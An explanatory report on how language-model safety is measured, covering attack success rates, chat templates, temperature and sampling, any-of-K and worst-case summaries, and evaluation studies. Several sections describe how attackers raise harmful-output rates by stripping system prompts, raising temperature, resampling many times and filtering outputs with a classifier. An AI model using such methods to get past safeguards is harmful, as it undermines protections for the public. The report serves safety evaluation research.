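# Summarizing language-model safety across prompts, templates and decoding settings

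## What a safety score has to summarize

Companies train the language models behind chat assistants to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud, and then test how well the training holds. Testers give the model a list of harmful requests and count how many it helps with. They usually report this count as a percentage of the requests, called the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe such rates as routine evidence for claims that one system is safer, or one attack more effective, than another.

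A single percentage leaves out a lot, because a model can respond to the same request in different ways. It can refuse under one set of instructions and comply under another. It can also refuse nine times in a row and comply on the tenth, even when nothing has changed between tries. A safety score summarizes all of these outcomes, and the method used to summarize them can affect the score more than the model's behavior does.

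### From a request to a verdict

When someone types a harmful request into a chat window, the model rarely receives those words alone. The company that runs the service usually puts a system prompt in front of them, with standing instructions about role, tone and limits. Software called the chat template then joins the system prompt, the user's message and any earlier turns into one sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that each message has a role (system, user or assistant), that special tokens separate the messages, and that the sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so that the natural continuation is a reply.

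Templates differ across model families. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) lists the different markers used by models from Meta (Llama), Alibaba (Qwen) and Google (Gemma). The Gemma 2 template has no slot for a system prompt, so the study gave its Llama and Qwen models a system prompt asking for safe answers but ran the Gemma model without one. Comparing the three therefore doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effects of its template and system prompt. The format also matters within one model. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) examined models that had become less safe after training on another model's outputs, and removed their templates piece by piece. The measured loss of safety varied with the format, and no single piece explained it.

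The configuration is everything fixed around a request when the model answers: the system prompt, the chat template, the decoding settings (the rules for picking each next token) and any safeguards, such as a filter that screens requests or replies. Small differences in configuration can shift a score. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran one automated attack against one model, Llama 3.1 8B, in six set-ups that a careful researcher might have chosen. With a system prompt, the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on the template version, the filter on the attack's text and the model's numerical precision. Without a system prompt, it dropped to 47%. A reader might have expected removing instructions to make the model easier to attack, so intuition is a poor guide to which configuration is the most dangerous.

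Once the model has replied, a judge decides whether the response counts as harmful. The judge can be a person, a simple program that looks for stock refusal phrases, or another language model. Judges make mistakes, and they need a rule for partial answers. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, had a model sort responses into refusals, full compliance, and partial answers with caveats. To get a single rate from those labels, someone has to decide how to count the partial answers.

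### How the model picks each token

A model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the decoding rule picks one token, the software appends that token to the sequence, and the cycle starts again. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, then

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

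*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example in which a customer-support assistant has four possible next tokens. The tokens' scores stay fixed, and only the temperature changes from column to column.

| Next token | Score | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
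| Ask for details | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the leading token, and a high one spreads it over the rest. If the leading token opened a refusal and the last one opened a harmful answer, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 would increase the chance of the harmful opening from about one in a thousand to about one in thirteen. If the two labels were swapped, the same change would cut that chance from 87% to 45%. The effect of temperature on safety therefore depends on which responses are already likely. An agreeable opening also doesn't always lead to a harmful response, since, as Beyer and colleagues point out, the model can still recover and finish safely.

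Two other common settings shorten the list of candidate tokens before one is drawn. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. In the example, with k = 2 and a temperature of 1, the first two tokens end up with probabilities of about 0.76 and 0.24, and the other two can no longer occur. Top-p sampling keeps the shortest list of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At p = 0.9, it keeps the first three tokens and removes the fourth. Either rule can make an unlikely harmful opening impossible at that step, which is one reason to report decoding settings alongside a safety score.

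Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, without a random draw. When the software samples tokens instead, it uses a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces a random-looking stream of numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed yields the same text if the model and input are the same and the software and hardware behave identically. Testers change the seed to get a new sample.

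A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero in the formula, so software generally treats that setting as greedy decoding, which should produce the same output every time but doesn't always. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 completions of one harmless prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman, generated by a large Qwen model at temperature zero, included 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000. At the next token, 992 completions began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

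The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the order of addition depends on the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the model outputs, and all later text then follows from a different word. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same explanation. When the Thinking Machines engineers replaced the routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions matched, but generation was slower.

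Safety verdicts also vary between runs at temperature zero. Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, five times each at this setting, and between 5% and 12% of the requests received more than one verdict, depending on the model. For one model, judge noise alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 requests with changing verdicts. A single greedy run is still far steadier than a single draw at a high temperature, but the model may respond differently the next time.

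### A table with four dimensions

The full result of a safety test is a table with four dimensions: requests, configurations, repeated samples and verdicts. Each cell records whether a judge counted a particular response as harmful. Most tests use one judge once, so the verdict dimension often has only one entry, but adding a second judge or running the same judge again adds another.

Larsen's experiment used four temperatures and five seeds for each of 876 requests, producing 17,520 responses per model. (Larsen counts these settings as 20 configurations. This report counts them as four configurations with five samples each, since a new seed only draws again from the same probabilities.) When asked one of the requests, for harmful instructions, the model refused 3 times in 20, answered partly 9 times and answered fully 8 times. The harmful share is 40% if only full answers count and 85% if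 partial answers count too. A tester could also report whether the model ever complied, which it did, or whether it always complied, which it did not.

These counts depend on the per-request probability, the chance that one sampled response to a given request, in a given configuration, is harmful. Testers can't observe this probability directly, so they estimate it from repeated samples. Even when every sample is a refusal, there may still be a small chance of harm. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes this point about the standard estimator for repeated attempts, which returns zero when no attempt has succeeded, even though the true probability may be above zero.

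An invented example shows how much the summaries can differ. In the ordinary configuration, which accounts for 90% of use, the judge finds 0, 1 and 2 harmful responses to requests A, B and C, with ten samples per request. In a stripped configuration, which has no system prompt and accounts for the other 10%, the counts are 0, 5 and 10.

| Summary | How it collapses the table | Value in the example |
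|---|---|---|
| One-shot rate | The share of harmful responses when each request gets one sample, estimated here from the average over ten | 10% ordinary, 50% stripped |
| Any-of-K rate (K = 10) | The share of requests with at least one harmful response among K | 67% in both |
| All-of-K rate (K = 10) | The share of requests for which all K responses are harmful | 0% ordinary, 33% stripped |
| Worst-configuration rate | The highest harmful-response rate in any single tested configuration | 50% |
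| Use-weighted rate | The average harmful-response rate, with each configuration weighted by its share of real use | 14% |

The 10% and the 67% for the ordinary configuration come from the same thirty responses. The any-of-10 rate is the same for both configurations, although one produces five times as many harmful responses as the other.

The worst-configuration rate applies one configuration to every request. A looser count treats a request as a success for the attacker if it succeeds under any configuration, so different requests can succeed under different configurations. Chouldechova and colleagues define the two separately and note that both figures generally rise as the tester adds options. A worst case found among three configurations is therefore hard to compare with one found among fifty.

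The two repeated-sample rates resemble measures used in tests of ability. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) defines pass@k, originally a measure of code-writing, as the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k as the probability that all k are. In a safety test, the "success" is the harm, so a high score is bad. *BARC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents whose ordinary tasks can lead to harmful actions, reports the share of tasks in which none of five attempts broke a safety boundary. That figure is one minus the any-of-5 rate of harm, although it resembles an all-of-K rate.

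Researchers call nearly all of these quantities attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish them by their estimand, the statistical term for the exact quantity that a reported number is meant to estimate. They liken the problem to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. More patients would not fix that comparison, because the two numbers measure different things. Comparing a one-shot rate for one model with an any-of-50 rate for another has the same problem.

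### Why open-weight models raise the stakes

A company that hosts a model controls much of its configuration. It can fix the template, add a system prompt, limit the temperature and run filters. Beyer and colleagues observe that a provider could also notice and block a user who sends large numbers of nearly identical prompts. An average over the configurations the company runs therefore describes the service as deployed, and the company has the records to compute it.

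An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The user then sets every part of the configuration. They can delete the system prompt, alter the template, leave out the filters, choose any temperature and draw a thousand samples overnight with no provider to notice. Hydari and Iqbal add that people who host a model themselves may control even the numerical routines and the batching. A developer can recommend settings for such a model but cannot hold anyone to them, and has no central log of use from which to work out the weights. A good score in the recommended configuration says little about a user who has reason to leave it, and that user is the one a misuse test is about. (Such users can also retrain the model. That changes the model itself, so it falls outside the table.)

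### Three questions behind one number

Readers come to a safety score with different questions, and the summaries above do not serve them equally.

Some people want to know whether anyone can make the model do harm at all. One verified harmful response is enough to show that someone can, whichever configuration produced it and however many samples it took. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of adversarial testing an "existence proof", and they exempt it from their criticism of attack success rates because it does not claim to measure a frequency. Worst-configuration and any-of-K rates extend the question from one request to a whole list, but only within the configurations and number of attempts that the tester tried. Finding no harm is much less conclusive, because the next configuration or sample might produce it.

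Others want to know how often the model will do harm in use. They need a use-weighted rate, measured with decoding settings like those users actually have. Beyer and colleagues criticize the habit of testing with greedy decoding because deployed chat systems usually sample. The rate also depends on the harmful requests in the benchmark, which its makers choose. It predicts how often the model will do harm in use only if those requests resemble the ones users send.

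A safety score also has to reflect how much effort it takes to get a harmful answer. A model that produces one on the first try and a model that does so only after ten thousand tries can have the same any-of-10,000 rate, but the second is much harder to exploit in an afternoon. Researchers therefore have to report the attacker budget, which is the limit on the attacker's attempts, computation, money or time. Beyer and colleagues found that most papers report success at one budget, typically the one that gives the highest success rate with the available resources. They ask researchers to compare attacks either at equal budgets or at equal success rates. A robustness curve plots measured attack success against the attacker budget, so it shows how success changes as the budget grows. The all-of-K rate also bears on effort, because a person who needs a harmful answer every time and cannot easily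 check which answers are good gets little from a model that complies once in fifty tries.

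## What the arithmetic says about averages, maxima and repeated attempts

Many differences between these summaries follow from their definitions, so a reader can work them out without testing a model. For example, a hypothetical model runs in four configurations. The company's own app receives 80% of the harmful requests, and 1% of its responses to them are harmful. A partner's app receives 12% of the requests and has a harmful-response rate of 2%. The developer interface receives 7% and has a rate of 5%. The remaining 1% go to a configuration with no system prompt, where the rate is 40%.

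### Five summaries of four rates

With these shares as weights, the use-weighted rate is

$$0.80 \times 1\% + 0.12 \times 2\% + 0.07 \times 5\% + 0.01 \times 40\% = 1.79\%.$$

A plain average counts each configuration once, regardless of how often it is used, and gives (1 + 2 + 5 + 40)/4 = 12%. The worst-configuration rate is 40%.

Percentiles fall between the average and the maximum. The 95th percentile of use is the rate 95% of the way along when all use is ordered from the lowest rate to the highest. The two apps cover the first 92% and the developer interface covers the next 7%, so the 95th percentile is the developer interface's rate, 5%. A tail average is the mean of everything beyond that point. The worst 5% of use consists of the 1% in the stripped configuration and 4% from the developer interface, so its mean rate is (1 × 40% + 4 × 5%)/5 = 12%, which equals the plain average only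 by coincidence.

Financial risk managers call the percentile "value at risk" and the tail average "conditional value at risk", or CVaR. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, bring both to the choice of prompts for language models and write them in a common form. If $Q(\beta)$ is the value at position $\beta$ along the line, each summary is a weighted average

$$R = \int_0^1 \psi(\beta)\,Q(\beta)\,d\beta,$$

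where the weights $\psi$ add up to one. Equal weights everywhere give the use-weighted rate. Putting all the weight at 0.95 gives the percentile, and spreading it evenly from 0.95 to 1 gives the tail average. If the tail shrinks to the worst 1% of use, the result is 40%, the same as the worst-configuration rate. The choice among these summaries is therefore a choice of how much weight the bad end of the line gets.

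Two changes to the example show what affects each summary. In the first, the stripped configuration's rate doubles from 40% to 80%. In the second, its rate stays at 40%, but its share of use grows from 1% to 10% and the share of the company's app falls by the same amount.

| Summary | Original example | Stripped rate doubles | Stripped use grows to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-weighted rate | 1.79% | 2.19% | 5.30% |
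| Plain average | 12% | 22% | 12% |
| 95th percentile of use | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Mean over the worst 5% of use | 12% | 20% | 40% |
| Worst-configuration rate | 40% | 80% | 40% |

The percentile does not change at first, because nothing beyond the 95% mark affects it, and then jumps from 5% to 40% when the stripped configuration crosses that mark. The growth in use does not affect the worst-configuration rate or the plain average. The plain average has the further weakness that it depends on how the tester draws up the list. If the tester enters two nearly identical stripped configurations instead of one, the plain average rises from 12% to 17.6%, although neither the model nor its users have changed.

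There is also more than one formula for a tail average. Some authors define CVaR as the mean of all values at or above the percentile. In the example, that mean covers 8% of use, including the whole developer interface, and comes to 9.4% instead of 12%. The two formulas agree when values vary smoothly, but a report on a handful of configurations needs to specify which one it uses.

### Each request's own worst configuration

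The looser count from the previous section, which lets each request succeed under its own worst configuration, can be well above the worst-configuration rate. Suppose the list has 100 requests and the model always gives the same response to a given request in a given configuration. The four configurations then produce 1, 2, 5 and 40 harmful responses. The looser count is 40 if the requests that succeed in the stripped configuration include all those that succeed in the others, and 1 + 2 + 5 + 40 = 48 if no request succeeds in more than one configuration. Averaging each request's worst result therefore gives a rate between 40% and 48%.

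The same limits hold when responses vary. A request's highest probability across the four configurations is at least its probability in the stripped configuration and at most the sum of its probabilities in all four. Averaging these bounds over requests again gives 40% and 48%.

The gap is small here because one configuration is the worst for most requests. If each of four configurations produced harmful responses to a different quarter of the requests, the worst-configuration rate would be 25% and the average of each request's worst result would be 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues call attacks "universal" when one method serves for every request and "goal-specific" when the method can vary. The lower figure is relevant to an attacker who copies a single known configuration from a forum, and the higher one to someone who has one particular request and will try every configuration on it.

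### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can't change the configuration can still ask again. Suppose that a request has per-request probability $p$ and that the attempts are independent, meaning that each new response is a fresh draw from the same probabilities. One attempt avoids harm with probability $1-p$, and $K$ attempts all avoid it with probability $(1-p)^K$. So

$$P(\text{at least one of } K \text{ is harmful}) = 1-(1-p)^K, \qquad P(\text{all } K \text{ are harmful}) = p^K.$$

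*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula for a single request, $1-(1-p)^K$, where $p$ is the chance that one attempt produces a harmful response, and then averages it over a benchmark's requests to get the any-of-K rate. For a request with $p$ = 2%, the chance of at least one harmful response is 18% after ten attempts, 64% after fifty, 87% after a hundred and just over 99% after 228. While $Kp$ is small, the chance is close to $Kp$, so doubling the attempts almost doubles it, but further attempts add less as the chance approaches 100%.

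The same formula gives the probability that the first harmful response arrives within $K$ attempts, $1-(1-p)^K$. The average wait is $1/p$ attempts, or fifty when $p$ is 2%. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) proposes this waiting time as a safety measure for individual prompts. Many prompts will not have produced an unsafe response when the sampling budget runs out, so the method draws on survival analysis, the branch of statistics that handles similar cases, such as patients who are still alive when a study ends. For each new prompt, it predicts a lower bound on the number of samples needed to get an unsafe response, with a guarantee on how often such bounds hold.

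An attacker can overcome a safer configuration by trying repeatedly. Suppose, in the four-configuration example, that every request's chance of success equals its configuration's average. One attempt in the stripped configuration then succeeds 40% of the time, and an attacker who has only the company's app reaches the same chance of at least one success after 51 attempts. An attacker who has four attempts and access to every configuration does better if they know which one is weakest. Making all four attempts in the stripped configuration gives an 87% chance of at least one success, compared with 45% for one attempt in each configuration.

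The independence assumption fits someone who resends an identical request to a model with no memory of the last try. Attempts aren't independent if an attacker rewords the request after each refusal, because later attempts may be better than the first, or if the service suspends accounts after several refusals.

### Why the spread between requests matters

The 51-attempt figure also depends on every request being equally likely to get a harmful response, and it can be completely different if they aren't. For example, two models could both have a one-shot rate of 2%. In the "even" model, every request has a 2% chance of getting a harmful response. In the "fixed" model, 2% of requests always get one and the other 98% never do. If 1,000 requests are run once through each model, both will produce about 20 harmful responses.

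After fifty attempts per request, the even model has given at least one harmful response to about 64% of the requests, and the fixed model to only 2%. The share of requests that get a harmful response on all fifty attempts is practically zero for the even model and 2% for the fixed one. A second pass through the requests is enough to tell the models apart. In the fixed model the same 20 requests succeed again, whereas in the even model probably no request succeeds twice. Yet testers often skip the second pass. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many evaluations of AI agents for reporting only the one-attempt rate, often from a single run.

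These two models are the extremes because the function $1-(1-p)^K$ is concave in $p$ for any $K$ above one, so it climbs steeply from zero and then levels off. Raising a request's success probability per attempt from 0% to 2% adds 64 percentage points to its chance of succeeding within fifty attempts. Raising it from 20% to 22% adds almost nothing, because the request was already nearly certain to succeed. Spreading a fixed amount of probability over many requests therefore produces more successes than concentrating it in a few, an instance of Jensen's inequality. The table divides the same 2% average in four ways.

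| How the 2% is spread | Any-of-50 rate | All-of-50 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every request at 2% | 64% | about 0% |
| Half the requests at 4%, half at zero | 44% | about 0% |
| One request in ten at 20%, the rest at zero | 10% | about 0% |
| One request in fifty at 100%, the rest at zero | 2% | 2% |

A one-shot rate of $m$ is compatible with an any-of-K rate anywhere from $m$ to $1-(1-m)^K$, and with an all-of-K rate anywhere from $m^K$ to $m$. Converting one rate into another therefore requires information about how the one-shot rate varies across requests. A setting such as temperature can also raise the any-of-K rate without changing the average one-shot rate, if it moves many requests from zero to slightly above zero.

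Real models fall at very different points between the extremes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking, with 20 attempts at each. Success here means completing the task, not causing harm, but the arithmetic is the same. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B completed 51.7% of tasks on a single attempt, 89.4% at least once in twenty attempts and 10.9% all twenty times. If every task had been equally hard for it, the last two figures would have been almost 100% and almost zero. If it had either always completed or always failed each task, both would have been 51.7%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was much closer to this second pattern, completing 66.5% on a single attempt and 47.5% all twenty times. In a safety test, an attacker who kept trying would succeed on far more requests against a model that behaved like Qwen3.8-27B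 than its single-attempt rate suggested.

The curve's shape also affects how testers should estimate these rates. Suppose a request produces one harmful response in ten runs and the tester wants its any-of-5 rate. Putting the observed 10% into the formula gives 41%. The standard estimator, which *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, gives alongside its all-of-K counterpart, is

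$$1-\binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}$$

for $c$ harmful responses in $n$ runs, and it gives 50%. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* explains, the estimator takes every possible group of $K$ runs from those on record and finds the share of groups with at least one success. Half of all groups of five contain the one harmful run. The simple substitution comes out too low on average, because on a concave curve an underestimate of $p$ pulls the result down further than an equal overestimate pushes it up. The estimator works only while $K$ is no larger than $n$, so ten runs per request can't yield an any-of-50 rate without further assumptions about the spread.

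### Why a maximum depends on the search

Adding a configuration can never lower the maximum, so the true worst rate among the tested configurations is a lower bound on the true worst rate among all possible ones. How close the bound comes depends on which configurations are tested and how many. Suppose 5% of all the configurations a user might set up are as bad as the stripped one. A tester who picks three at random has a 14% chance of including at least one of them, and a tester who picks fifty has a 92% chance. These figures come from the formula for repeated attempts, with configurations in place of responses. The tester who picks three will probably report a much lower maximum for the same model.

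Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, wrote ten paraphrases of each request in a benchmark and tested them alongside the original. This example, too, concerns answer quality rather than harm. They scored each answer by its estimated chance of beating an answer from GPT-4. Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.2% across the eleven wordings, which is also the expected score for one wording picked at random. Taking the worst of the eleven for each request gave 9.4%. A developer who tested one wording could therefore report about 29% for the same model that a rival, reporting the worst of eleven, scored at 9.4%.

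Chance also raises the measured maximum. Suppose fifty configurations all have a true harmful-response rate of exactly 2%, and a tester samples 100 responses from each. There is about a 93% chance that at least one configuration will show five or more harmful responses. The tester would then report a worst-configuration rate of 5% or higher for a model that has no bad configuration. A measured maximum can therefore overstate the worst rate among the configurations tested, and it can still understate the worst rate overall if an untested configuration is worse. Sampling the worst configuration again and reporting only the new responses removes the overstatement. Nothing in the data can correct for untested configurations, so a report should state how many configurations were tested and how they were chosen alongside the maximum.

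### What speaks for the worst case and for the average

Cao and colleagues argue for reporting the worst case because ordinary users can't be expected to know which wording a model handles best, so the lowest score among equivalent wordings is the performance they can count on. The argument is stronger in a misuse test, because the attacker chooses the configuration. In the four-configuration example, anyone who can remove the system prompt faces a model that helps 40% of the time, even though 99% of requests arrive under other configurations. A maximum also requires no data on how a model is used, so it can be reported for open-weight models.

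One objection to the maximum is that it discards almost all the other information. A model with harm rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 40% gets the same score as one with 40% throughout, and halving the rates in the three common configurations doesn't change the score. The maximum also treats every configuration as equally easy to reach. If the 40% rate occurs only without the system prompt, and only the company's own staff can remove that prompt, the risk comes from insiders and not from the public. Testers also can't rely on a standard list of bad cases to shorten the search. Cao and colleagues found that the Llama models they tested shared the same worst wording for only 2% of requests, and the Gemma models for 13%.

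People who defend the average argue that it gives the number of harmful responses, which none of the other summaries does. If the invented model receives a million harmful requests, a use-weighted rate of 1.79% means 17,900 harmful responses, 4,000 of them from the stripped configuration. Chouldechova and colleagues accept comparisons between averages when the requests come from real interactions with a deployed system, because a difference then reflects how often the system complies in typical use. Even very low averages matter at this scale. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that harmful outputs are often rare in models that are considered safe but would still occur at the volumes of a real deployment.

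An average weights prompts by someone's assumptions about how a model is used, and an attacker doesn't follow those assumptions. Small samples can also miss rare behaviors. A behavior that occurs on average once in 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that any test that samples from a fixed set of ordinary prompts keeps the frequencies right but can't resolve rare events. The study used a targeted search to estimate how often twelve models produce extremely long, costly outputs, and the estimates varied substantially with the assumed distribution of prompts. Better sampling can reduce the statistical error, but someone still has to decide which prompts count as typical.

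### Percentiles, tail averages and guarantees

Zollo and colleagues argue for percentiles by considering an organization that has to choose a system prompt. The prompt with the best average may still produce intolerable responses for some users, while requiring that no response ever be bad would rule out every prompt. With a percentile, the organization can set a limit that it can check, such as requiring at least 92.5% of responses to score below 0.05 for toxicity.

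That example depends on a graded score. When the judge only labels responses harmful or harmless, a percentile of single responses carries almost no information. In the four-configuration example, 98.21% of responses are harmless, so the 95th percentile response is "harmless" and would remain so until the use-weighted rate of harmful responses passed 5%. The reader also needs to know what was ranked, because "the 95th percentile" could refer to any of three rankings. The example above ranked use by the rate of its configuration, while Zollo and colleagues rank individual responses. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) ranks 700 harmful requests by a classifier's estimate of how likely each response is to be harmful. It reports seven percentiles of those estimates, from the 10th to the 99th, along with the share above a cut-off of 0.4.

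A percentile's main weakness is that it does not reflect how extreme the values beyond it are. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) therefore uses the tail average as its main safety statistic. The study collected eleven models' responses to 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models, two of them among the eleven, graded the responses for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability, and the study combined the grades into one risk score. It concludes that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the worst 5%, but its published scores give that claim little support. Among the safer models, the two with the closest averages are Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with means of 0.46 and 0.45 and tail averages of 3.50 and 3.78. Ranking all eleven models by tail average instead of mean only swaps those two. Models with similar means can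 in principle have very different tail averages, but in this test the tail average added little to the ranking. Each tail average also rests on only about 45 prompts, and Abhishek and colleagues say that it does not estimate real-world rates of harm.

Any of these summaries can carry a statistical guarantee, and the simplest is for the mean. Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true harmful-response rate is no more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ above the rate measured on $n$ independent samples. With 3,500 samples and 95% confidence, this margin is 2.1 percentage points, so a measured rate of 1.79% gives an upper bound of 3.9% on the true rate. A tester who compares 20 system prompts has 20 chances to be misled by luck. Dividing $\delta$ by 20 corrects for this and raises the bound to 4.7%. Sharper inequalities give tighter bounds, but halving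 the margin still generally takes four times as many samples.

*Prompt Risk Control* turns such bounds into a way of choosing a prompt. The tester must fix a list of candidate prompts in advance, run each on the same sample of queries, compute an upper bound on the chosen summary and discard every prompt whose bound is above the limit. The tester can then pick the most helpful remaining prompt. Zollo and colleagues tried this with 20 prompts and 3,500 queries on Flan-T5-XXL, an open model from Google, using the 92.5% toxicity limit. The prompt with the best average helpfulness exceeded the limit on fresh queries, while the prompt chosen by the procedure stayed within it. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) extends the method to candidates that a tester writes one after another in response to earlier results, which is closer to how people develop prompts.

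All these guarantees assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries users send, and misuse breaks that assumption. When Zollo and colleagues moved from ordinary queries to deliberately harmful ones, the bound on median toxicity computed from the ordinary queries failed, because it was 0.00078, slightly below the measured median of 0.00083. A corrected bound of 0.01541 held, but it was almost 19 times the measured median, and computing it required a large sample of the harmful queries. The guarantees also assume that users run the model at the tested temperature, which the developer of an open-weight model can't enforce. Even when every assumption holds, a limit on 92.5% of responses leaves the other 7.5% unrestricted, and a person seeking harmful responses will be looking among those.

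## Experiments that vary temperature and other decoding settings

Several later studies of temperature and safety respond to an experiment by Huang and colleagues (2023), who sent harmful requests to open-weight chat models under 49 decoding settings. The settings covered temperatures up to 1.0 and a range of top-k and top-p values. The team sampled eight responses to each request at every setting, for a total of 392 per request. One trained classifier picked the response that looked most like a successful attack, and a second classifier decided whether it was one. Huang and colleagues concluded that models are more vulnerable under some decoding settings than others. They also suspected that safety training fits models too closely to their default settings, a hypothesis that *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) later took up.

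An any-of-392 rate can't show which settings are dangerous, or whether any of them are. A request with a 1% chance of a harmful response per attempt has a 98% chance of at least one in 392 attempts, so a high rate may come entirely from the number of attempts. (The same problem affects Huang's claim to have beaten a rival attack, which got only one response per request.)

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the number of attempts. They used the same 100 requests and the same classifiers on two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They sampled 49 responses per request at every setting, so a tester can compare 49 responses from a single setting with one response from each of 49 settings. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, which brought the total to about 250,000 responses per model.

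The 13B model's one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but its any-of-49 rate rose as temperature, k or p increased. The model showed the same pattern on 160 requests from another benchmark. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the settings themselves don't raise attack success, and that the increase comes from combining random settings with many attempts. This conclusion fits the 13B model better than the 7B model from the same family, because the 7B model's one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature.

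### How a higher temperature changes individual requests

Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 samples per request, which let them estimate the probability of a harmful response for each of the 100 requests and see how it changed as the temperature rose. The probability fell for many requests. At the same time, more requests moved from effectively zero to slightly above it. Softmax allows for both changes, since a higher temperature takes probability from the most likely opening, whether it is a refusal or a harmful answer. In the 13B model's average, the two changes roughly cancelled out.

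An invented example with 100 requests shows how much temperature can affect the summaries. At a low temperature, the model always answers 20 of the requests harmfully and always refuses the other 80. At a high temperature, it refuses those 20 requests 20% of the time and answers the other 80 harmfully 5% of the time.

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Per-request probability, 20 weakly guarded requests | 100% | 80% |
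| Per-request probability, 80 well-guarded requests | 0% | 5% |
| One-shot rate | 20% | 20% |
| Any-of-49 rate | 20% | 94% |
| All-of-49 rate | 20% | about 0% |

Testers with the same responses can reach different conclusions about temperature, each correct for the quantity measured. One who reports the one-shot rate will find that temperature makes no difference, another will find that it more than quadruples attack success, and a third, using the all-of-49 rate, will find that it removes the problem.

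The any-of-49 rate matters only if an attacker can recognize the harmful response among the refusals. To test this, Chouldechova and colleagues used a separate classifier to choose one response from each set for the judge to evaluate, as Huang's team had done. The attack success rate was only modestly lower than when the judge was used to choose the response. Sorting through the responses is therefore not much of an obstacle for an attacker with a reasonable classifier, at least for these requests.

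A company that hosts a model like the 13B one and blocks repeated requests has little reason to worry about temperature, because the one-shot rate barely changes. For an open-weight model, the relevant result is the rise in the any-of-49 rate, because users can repeat a request as often as they like.

### Changed verdicts in Larsen's four models

Larsen measured a similar loss of consistency in four newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Larsen sent them 876 requests from two standard lists, AdvBench and HarmBench, without a system prompt or any attempt to disguise the requests. Top-k and top-p were off, so temperature was the only sampling setting in effect. Larsen revised the study in October 2026, so older citations give different numbers.

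The table gives the share of requests whose five responses at each temperature received more than one label (refusal, partial answer or full compliance).

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |

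Changed verdicts became more common in all four models as temperature rose. Their share grew more than fourfold for Llama 3.1 8B but only by about half for Qwen 3 8B, where it was already near its maximum at a temperature of 0.3. Most of the increase happened at low temperatures. Gemma's share rose by 7.7 points in total, 5.0 of them between temperatures 0 and 0.3.

More changed verdicts don't mean more harm, since full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of responses. Larsen suggests that the models may have written less coherent text at that temperature and so failed to engage with the request, which would not make them safer in any useful sense. The labels don't show whether this happened, because the judge had no category for incoherent text.

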